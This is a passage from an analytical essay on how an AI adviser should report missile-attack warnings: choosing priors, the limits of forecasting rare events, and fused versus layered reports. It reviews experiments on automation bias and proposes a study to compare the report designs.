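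Sceptics can reply that being able to state a number does not make it worth using. No set of past attacks can be used to estimate a rate. Analysts often know little about how a foreign leader thinks, and the leader may not have decided whether to attack. When Sadat changed his mind in 1972, Israeli intelligence became wrong about Egypt even though the analysts' reasoning had not changed.

Visible preparations may not reveal much about intent, because preparing for defence can look like preparing for attack. A government may disperse its missiles, recall crews and send more coded messages because it fears an attack or because it is planning one. SAC's bombers starting their engines in June 1980 would have looked to a Soviet observer much like preparations for a real strike. These signs are much more useful for judging whether a government is calm or worried than for judging whether it is frightened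 or aggressive.

The sceptics are right that a single figure would overstate what anyone knows. But a president who gets no figure will still act on some prior estimate, probably without noticing, so giving a range with reasons seems better than giving no figure.

### What forecasting records show

AI systems now have a good record on ordinary forecasting questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that when the forecasting website Metaculus compared professional forecasters with AI bots, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another benchmark.

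An AI adviser might therefore estimate the chance of a border clash or a new round of sanctions about as well as a good analyst. But that is very little evidence that its estimates would be accurate for events with a chance of 1 in 100,000. The spring 2026 tournament had 297 scored questions, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, and typical ones concerned Tesla's deliveries and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares. Suppose a forecaster had given all 297 events a chance of 1 in 100,000, and none had happened. By the 3/n rule, this would show only that such events probably happen less than about 1% of the time. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent questions, or about 1,000 tournaments of that size.

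Tournament scores would barely reflect the error either. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. When nothing happens, a forecast of 1 in 1,000 scores 0.000001 and a forecast of 1 in 100,000 scores even closer to zero. That difference would be too small to distinguish from random variation in the scores, but after an alarm the first forecast leads to a 91% chance of attack and the second to a 9% chance.

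In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander points out that tournaments mostly measure forecasters against one another, and that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the question is whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The answer to "Will there be a nuclear attack tomorrow?" has likewise been the same every day for more than 80 years. Humans and AI could score equally well on that question every day while both giving probabilities that are wrong by a factor of 100.

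Some of the recorded skill may also come from other people's forecasts. *The copier line* finds that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench demonstrably beat the market price they were shown. An adviser judging an adversary's secret plans would have no comparably informed market price to start from.

Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that Metaculus questions are all short-term. This matters less for missile warning, which also concerns the very near future. A more serious worry is that forecasters can do well for years and then fail when a field stops following its usual pattern. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. His example is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that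 year. The start of a nuclear war would be a far bigger break with the past.

### An adversary who responds

An adversary's plans might depend on which attacks the defender considers plausible, whereas a patient's chance of having a disease does not depend on her doctor's expectations. If the adversary knows that a warning system discounts some form of attack, that form becomes more attractive to him.

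If the adversary learned of the discount in the five-missile example and became 50% likely to open an attack with five missiles, the correct likelihood ratio would return to 9,900. A system that still used 198 would report a 0.2% chance of attack on a quiet day when the correct figure was 9%. Its record on past false alarms would not reveal the error.

Keeping the discount secret would help, but Petrov's reasoning about five missiles has been public for decades. Designers could also limit how far the form of an attack can lower the ratio. At the least, they should not give any feasible form a probability of zero, because, as Lund and Iyer note, no amount of evidence can then raise it. Suppose the designers assume that at least 1 attack in 10 would take the form the system rates least plausible. The ratio for five missiles is then 1,980, and the posterior on a quiet day is about 2%, which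 is probably tolerable. But with the crisis prior of 1 in 1,000, the posterior is 66% instead of 17%, so this protection against a clever adversary would have made the false alarm of 1983 look much more dangerous.

The system's own warnings can also change what the adversary intends. Horowitz and colleagues use the term "inadvertent escalation" for a deliberate act by a state that does not realise it has crossed an adversary's red line. Suppose an AI adviser reports a higher risk of attack and its government puts forces on alert. The adversary responds by putting its own forces on alert, which the adviser treats as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. After four rounds, a prior probability of 0.1% has risen to 7.5%.

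Most of that increase is a mistake, because the adversary would probably have responded to the alerts whether or not it was planning an attack. But some of it may be real. A frightened government is more likely to strike first, so a prior that was right at the beginning of the crisis can become too low because of what the system's users did. This is one reason Perroots's advice in 1983 not to match the Soviet alert looks wise. Horowitz and colleagues also expect countries to be more willing to accept risky automation if they fear losing their ability to retaliate, which suggests that such a system might appear in the countries that are already most afraid.

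A president deciding whether to raise an alert therefore needs both the probability of an attack if he raises it and the probability if he does not. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They have probably improved since, but the experts he spoke to would not guess by how much. The Institute is now studying cause and effect with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which is impossible with a real nuclear crisis.

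### Where the prior could come from

An AI adviser could supply the prior. It could revise it every minute and read far more intelligence than any analyst, but nobody could check its estimates at the necessary scale. It would also be hard to keep the alarm from influencing the prior. During an alarm, intelligence traffic would fill with messages about the alarm, and an adviser that treated these as signs of hostility would count the same evidence twice. Designers could avoid this by fixing the prior at its value just before the alarm.

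An intelligence staff could instead set the prior in advance. Its members would have time to argue about the figure and record their reasons before any alarm could influence them. They could still be badly wrong, as Israeli military intelligence was the day before the 1973 war. The figure could also be out of date within a day, so the staff would need to revise it often in a crisis.

The decision-maker has the authority to judge the probability of hostile intent and may have private knowledge about it. But a president who chooses a prior after hearing that missiles are on the way is likely to be influenced by the news, and most people handle base rates badly even without that pressure. Discussing the prior at a regular briefing, before there is an alarm, could avoid some of these problems.

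The last option is for officials who cannot settle on a single prior to agree on a range, such as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The table compares this range with the break-even prior for several decisions, using the thresholds from the first section.

| Sensor evidence | Decision and threshold | Break-even prior | What the range implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | Wake more officers, 1% | 1 in 980,000 | Wake them |
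| One alarm | Launch, 99% | about 1 in 100 | Do not launch |
| Two alarms, shared fault | Launch, 99% | about 1 in 200 | Do not launch |
| Two alarms, independent failures | Launch, 99% | 1 in 9,900 | Depends on the prior |

In the first three rows, officials' estimates of the probability of hostile intent can differ by a factor of 100 without changing what they would do. Their disagreement matters only in the last row, where a single figure would hide it. In that case, the president would have to judge the adversary's intentions himself or, if there is time, wait for more evidence.

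Officials could also misuse a range, by making it so wide that it never settles anything or by narrowing it to hide a colleague's dissent. Lund and Iyer's proposal for likelihood ratios would help. They want experts to state what counts as a reasonable model, show the range of answers those models give, and then repeat this under stricter or looser criteria. An intelligence staff could do the same by giving one range for all its members' views and a narrower one for the views of those who assume that the adversary expects retaliation to be certain. Directive 203 already requires analysts to state such assumptions.

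The best source is probably an intelligence staff that sets a range in advance. The president could change the range, and an AI system would check it for inconsistencies. The staff should also name events that would cancel the range, such as an attack on a warning satellite, because a range set when tensions are low could be useless an hour into a war.

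## What should an AI adviser report?

Even if intelligence staff agree on a range of priors in advance, designers still have to decide what a commander sees when an alarm sounds. A hypothetical alarm shows how much it matters whether the report is fused, separate or layered.

### Three reports of one alarm

At 09:02 an infrared satellite and a radar both report missiles heading for North America. These are the sensors from the first section, with likelihood ratios of 9,900 and 99. One program processes the data from both, and a fault in it causes half of the satellite's false alarms, so the double alarm has a ratio of about 19,400 instead of 980,100. That morning, the intelligence staff put the chance of an attack that day at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Another radar, which uses different software and also has a ratio of 99, should be able to detect any missiles by 09:08.

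If the adviser gives equal weight to both ends of the staff's range, its fused report would be:

> 09:02. Missile attack on North America: probability 91%.

A commander can read a fused report in two seconds. Everyone who reads it gets the same answer, and nobody has to combine the prior with the sensor evidence themselves, a calculation most people get wrong. Agahi suggests that AI could help officials under severe time pressure by bringing many sources together, and a fused report does this most fully. If the prior is sound, a hurried reader is unlikely to improve on the result.

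But neither end of the staff's range implies 91%. Reporting only that figure would also leave out the fact that six more minutes could change the answer completely.

A separate report would be longer:

> At 09:02, the satellite and the radar both reported missiles heading for North America. A double alarm like this is about 19,400 times as likely during an attack as on a day without one. This figure is not the probability of an attack, because it leaves out how likely an attack was before the alarm.

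This report leaves out the prior, so a reader cannot accidentally apply it twice. Engineers can defend most of the report with test results, and readers can disagree about the enemy's intentions without disputing the radar data. However, a hurried commander may ignore the last line and mistake 19,400 for the odds of an attack.

A layered report does the multiplication for each prior:

> At 09:02, the satellite and the radar both report missiles heading for North America. The probability of an attack is 16% if today's chance was 1 in 100,000 before the alarm, and 95% if it was 1 in 1,000. The intelligence staff set this range for today's chance at 06:00. Both percentages already allow for the political situation. The main doubt is that one program processes both sensors' data, so a fault in it could have caused both alarms. A radar with separate software will provide more evidence by 09:08.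 If it detects missiles, the 16% will rise to 95% and the 95% to 99.9%. If it detects nothing, the 16% will fall to 0.2% and the 95% to 16%.

The commander can now see that the answer depends on the prior and that the next radar matters a lot. But he has to read about 100 words, which takes around 25 seconds, and understanding them will take longer. The two probabilities may also confuse him. If he averages them, he will get about 56% instead of the fused report's 91%.

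Designers could add the 91% to the layered report, but many readers would probably look only at that figure. It seems better to keep it on a second screen for anyone who asks.

### What a layered report should contain

The commander's few lines should summarise a fuller report that the warning centre can check. The table lists what the full report needs, with the same alarm as the example.

| Item | Entry at 09:02 | Mistake it helps prevent |
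|---|---|---|
| What the sensors observed | Satellite and radar report missiles heading for North America | Treating an inference as an observation |
| Sensor health | Both passed their last self-test; the other radar works but cannot see yet | Taking a blind or broken sensor for a silent one |
| Each sensor's likelihood ratio | Satellite 9,900, radar 99, each with the range that tests allow | Trusting an error rate that nobody has measured well |
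| Shared causes of failure | One program handles both; combined ratio 19,400, possibly 9,800 to 980,000 | Multiplying ratios that are not independent |
| Judgements about the form of the attack | None applied; name anyone who adds one | Hiding a strategic judgement in sensor evidence |
| Range of priors | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000; intelligence staff, 06:00 today | Using an old or anonymous prior |
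| Combined results | 16% and 95% | Bad mental arithmetic |
| Break-even prior | 1 in 19,400 for a 50% threshold; about 1 in 200 for 99% | Arguing about priors that would not change the decision |
| Evidence still to come | Other radar by 09:08, with the result for each outcome | Acting just before an answer arrives |

The range for shared failures depends on how many of the satellite's false alarms the common program could cause. The ratio is about 980,000 if it causes none, because the two sensors then fail independently, and about 9,800 if it causes all of them, because the radar then adds nothing. At the lower prior, the probability of attack could be anywhere from 9% to 91%. An engineer who ruled out the shared fault would raise the estimate from 16% to 91%, almost as much as a severe crisis would. Whether the sensors share a software fault could be as important as Moscow's intentions,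 which leaders may naturally want to discuss, and somebody might be able to find out before the alarm.

People who rate the sensors should not see the combined results, because Edwards's experiment suggests that they may adjust their ratings to reach a total that feels right. The adviser should therefore split the full report across separate screens for different jobs.

### Alarms with more than two settings

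Most research on warning displays concerns devices much simpler than an AI adviser, such as ordinary alarms that either sound or stay silent. When fewer than half of a device's alarms are real, operators tend to respond more slowly, and some start to ignore it. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

The sensor described in the first section gives false alarms so rarely that few officers would ever hear one. The cry-wolf effect is a bigger danger lower down the chain, where crews handle harmless launches every day.

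In 1988, Robert Sorkin and colleagues tested a graded alarm, which indicates how likely an event is. People had to keep up with a tracking task while deciding whether a set of numbers contained a signal. The graded alarm could help them divide their attention without necessarily adding to their mental load. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, concluded that when an alarm indicates likelihood, people may respond to fewer alarms but are more likely to respond to true ones than to false ones. The benefit was clearest when people were busy.

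Grading alerts did not always help. In Colcombe's four experiments with a cockpit display that warned of nearby aircraft, aids with more false alarms made people worse at their other tasks, and grading the alerts did not make up for this. People may also ignore the extra grades. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey compared alarms with two, three and four stages, partly because they suspected that users of a four-stage alarm would treat the two lower stages as one and the two upper stages as another.

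These experiments give some reason to show a likelihood instead of a bare alarm. But both kinds of report combine all the evidence into one result, so the experiments don't test whether people benefit from seeing what a likelihood is based on.

### When people follow the machine

An AI adviser that confidently reports a single figure could lead its users into either of two errors. One is automation bias, which is relying on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. The other is algorithm aversion, which is rejecting the system's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

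*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had ten or seven seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change their own. Horowitz and Kahn made the recommendation right or wrong at random and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

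People changed their answers 23% of the time. With an AI adviser, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That may be right, but only 25 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so there is little evidence about experts. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since half the recommendations were right.

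In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier rounds, where the aircraft's features were visible enough to check, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8% and 18%.

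This is encouraging, but training in AI may not be the reason. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. The public managed 52%, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues still found a gap between the groups after adjusting for practice scores and background in AI, so something else about the cadets seems to matter too.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because it appears to include rounds in which cadets already agreed with the AI. With nine equally likely conditions, four of them involving AI, 236 cadets should have had about 520 easy rounds with AI advice in total. The study counts 516, so it appears not to have excluded rounds in which cadets had already given the right answer and kept it.

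Cadets switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when it had not (4.6%). The public hardly distinguished between the two. This suggests that trained officers would use information about sensor reliability if a report included it. In this experiment, however, it would not have helped them, because the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other.

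*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence an AI displayed. A second officer who agrees with a 91% warning may therefore look like an independent check even though some of his confidence came from the AI. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, predicts that AI will make leaders overconfident in nuclear crises, perhaps enough to believe that a first strike would succeed. This prediction is plausible, but it is based on argument rather than experiment.

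People can also be too sceptical of confident AI warnings. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people in a lie-detection task wrongly dismissed an AI's confident verdicts that someone was lying. An attack warning is an accusation too, but officers may react to it very differently.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that AI advisers should often replace recommendations with evidence for and against each option the person is considering. Miller thinks recommendations make people fixate on one possibility, and that explanations do little to prevent this because many people never engage with them.

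*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes perhaps the closest existing test of separate versus fused reporting. In it, 302 people judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no answer. A third saw only the evidence for the AI's answer, without being told which answer it was. The evidence was a set of log-likelihood ratios, one for each feature of the house, such as its age or location.

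| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% | 17.9 minutes |
| Evidence for all three prices | 53% | 24% | 18.1 minutes |
| Evidence for the AI's hidden answer | 54% | 41% | 18.6 minutes |

Showing people the evidence for every price reduced their agreement with the AI's wrong answers by about 21 percentage points, but increased their disagreement with its right ones by about 7. It also made their probabilities slightly more accurate and took no longer. However, the researchers had chosen 12 houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them. If both changes stayed the same size, the two kinds of mistake would balance when the AI was wrong 24% of the time. With a more accurate AI, showing its answer would lead to fewer mistakes overall. It could therefore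 be better for an adviser that is right 95% of the time to give its answer, unless following it in the other 5% would be disastrous, as it could be in nuclear warning.

In a smaller experiment, misleading evidence also led all the participants who saw evidence for every price to choose the wrong price for one house.

The AI's training data in the price experiment contained equal numbers of low, medium and high prices, so nobody had to combine evidence with an unequal prior. The experiment therefore supports showing evidence for several possibilities, but it did not test whether people can use a likelihood ratio when one possibility is extremely rare.

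In that study, the group that saw the AI's answer with supporting evidence had something close to a layered report with a headline, and it agreed with wrong answers most often. In another experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people making parole decisions agreed with the AI 59% of the time without added explanations of its fairness and 57% of the time with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. A layered report that begins with one large percentage may therefore work much like a fused one, which is another reason to put the results for both priors at the top.

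### Rare events

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, studied what happens when an AI's training data make a rare event look common. They gave 46 people lists of symptoms and asked whether each patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, which the instructions described as very rare in Europe. Participants used two AI advisers without knowing how either had been trained. One had learned from equal numbers of each disease. For the other, about 90% of the training cases were dengue.

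The adviser trained mostly on dengue doubled the odds that people would choose dengue after seeing its advice, relative to the change with the other adviser. Over time, people also chose dengue more often before seeing the advice. A missile detector whose training set contains too many launches poses the same danger, and the result suggests that a hidden prior can gradually change an officer's own expectations. However, people often rejected this adviser's advice when it was right.

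However, the test patients came from data with equal numbers of each disease, although the instructions described dengue as very rare. Anyone who correctly applied that information would have scored badly.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study in which students looked for cancerous cells in pictures of blood. When the cells really were less common, appearing in only 10% of pictures, the average student missed 51% of the pictures that showed one. A majority vote missed even more, because most students were making the same mistake. Some of their reluctance to report cancer was justified, since a doubtful picture is more likely to be harmless when cancer is rare.

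In a field experiment, 290 people labelled pictures, 20% of which were cancerous. Some participants received feedback on a separate set of pictures with the same share of cancerous ones, and others on a set that was half cancerous. Feedback on the balanced set reduced misses but increased false alarms. That may be a good trade-off for a hospital. A missile-warning crew trained on drills in which half the alarms were real might also miss fewer attacks, but it would be more inclined to believe a false alarm.

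Asking for probabilities instead of yes or no also helped when the feedback was mostly negative. Averaging nine people's probabilities and correcting the average for its known bias reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. A warning organisation could make this correction only if it had many cases with known answers, so correcting estimates of whether a launch has occurred would be much easier than correcting estimates of whether it is an attack.

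| Experiment | Were the important events rare? | Was there a short time limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn, aircraft | No | Yes, ten or seven seconds |
| Kahn and colleagues, aircraft | No | Yes, ten or seven seconds |
| Le and colleagues, house prices | No | No |
| von Felten and colleagues, diseases | Only in the instructions | No |
| Epping and colleagues, blood cells | Somewhat, 10% or 20% of pictures | No |

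None of these five experiments combined rare events with severe time pressure, and even Epping's 10% event rate is 10,000 times the lower prior probability of an attack.

### Would people combine the figures badly?

Many commanders would make mistakes when combining the sensor evidence with a prior, which is a serious objection to reporting the evidence separately. The objection is weaker for a layered report, which gives the result for each prior. The commander then only has to decide which prior is more believable and read the result beside it.

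He could still count the crisis twice by raising the 95% because the situation is tense. The line stating that the percentages already allow for the political situation is meant to prevent this. Nobody knows how well such a line would work. The radiologists who were told that their AI had used only the X-ray still failed to allow for the overlap.

### Would leaders choose the answer they want?

A range lets a leader choose 16% when he wants to wait and 95% when he wants to act, but a fused report also depends on a choice, because its designers decide how much weight to give each prior. If they gave the higher prior a weight of one tenth instead of one half, the 91% would become 68%, and the commander would have no way to know.

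The break-even prior limits what a leader can justify by choosing a prior within the staff's range. Suppose the government will launch only if the probability of an attack is at least 99%. At 09:02, neither prior gives a probability that high. To justify launching, the president would have to argue that the chance of an attack today was above 1 in 200 before the sensor evidence arrived. That is five times the top of the staff's range, and the system could record that he had overruled it. A determined president could still launch, but he would find it harder to present the decision as the machine's.

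The objection is stronger for lesser actions, such as sending bombers into the air at a threshold of 50%, because the choice of prior determines whether the threshold is met. Officials could agree beforehand which end of the range to use for each action, taking into account how an adversary might react to it.

### What if there is no time to read it?

Miller recommends giving evidence instead of answers mainly for infrequent decisions in which people have time to explore their options. A president with five minutes to decide would have little time to do that, however the evidence is displayed.

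The warning centre's staff could do most of the checking and pass on only the few lines in the specimen. Presidents and commanders could practise with the format so they know where to look. If even that is too long, a system could instead show the recommended action from a plan agreed in advance, but then the people who wrote the plan have largely made the decision.

In the example, a president with five minutes from 09:02 would have to decide by 09:07, one minute before the other radar can settle most of the doubt. The layered report shows this problem, but only a different policy can solve it. A country whose forces can survive an attack can wait for the radar, or even for the first explosion, and still be able to respond.

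### An experiment to compare the designs

An experiment could answer some of these questions if it included both false alarms and real attacks, with attacks about as rare as participants had been told. One version would randomly assign 600 cadets or junior officers to fused, separate or layered reports, 200 to each. Each person would complete 220 short watches, most of them uneventful. A briefing before each watch would describe either a quiet period or a crisis and give the true chance of an attack.

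The simulated warning system would detect 99% of attacks and give a false alarm in 5% of watches without an attack, so an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of about 20.

| Type of watch | Watches per person | Chance of attack | Real alarms per person, on average | False alarms per person, on average | Correct probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 200 | 1 in 200 | 1 | 10 | 9% |
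| Crisis | 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 | 1 | 51% |

The quiet watches reproduce the 9% from the first section without requiring 100,000 watches per attack. The program would draw attacks at random, so some participants would see none and nobody could predict when one would come. Each design would face about 200 attacks during quiet watches, which gives about an 80% chance of distinguishing a group that dismisses 10% of them from one that dismisses 20%. Training would use the same proportions, since Epping's results suggest that drills full of attacks would change how people respond.

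Participants would state a probability and choose whether to keep watching, wake senior officers or order retaliation. A mistaken retaliation would lose them 99 times as many points as a delayed response to a real attack. To create time pressure, researchers could measure how long each person normally needs and then allow 100%, 50% or 25% of that time, as in *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays* (Coury and Boulette, 1992).

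Some watches would test for specific mistakes. After the report appeared, a message might repeat news about the crisis that the stated prior already included. Anyone who then raised their estimate would be counting the news twice. In other watches, the message would contain something new, and a good judge should revise their estimate. The adviser would occasionally treat a switched-off sensor as if it were working and had detected nothing. Everyone could look up the sensor's status, but only the layered report would display it automatically.

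The researchers should score decisions separately for correct and incorrect AI reports. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, notes that the rates at which people agree with an AI or switch to its answer do not show whether they were right to rely on it. Half the participants could give their own estimate before seeing the report, which would show how the report changed it. The other half would see the report immediately, as in a real warning centre. The review also found little research on how reliance develops over time, so participants should return for another session some weeks later.

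The experiment would still be much less frightening than a real alarm, and a chance of 1 in 200 is easier to imagine than 1 in 100,000. A short set of questions using the real odds could show whether people make larger errors with smaller priors. The researchers could then repeat the main test with fewer participants, all serving warning officers working in their normal teams.

Governments may want to keep such results secret, but *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) recommends openly publishing research on fail-safe uses of AI in high-consequence systems where security allows. A comparison based on invented sensors would reveal nothing about real ones. If layered reports worked best with full time but fused reports worked best with a quarter of that time, designers could use the layered format by default and test a shorter format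 for the last minutes.
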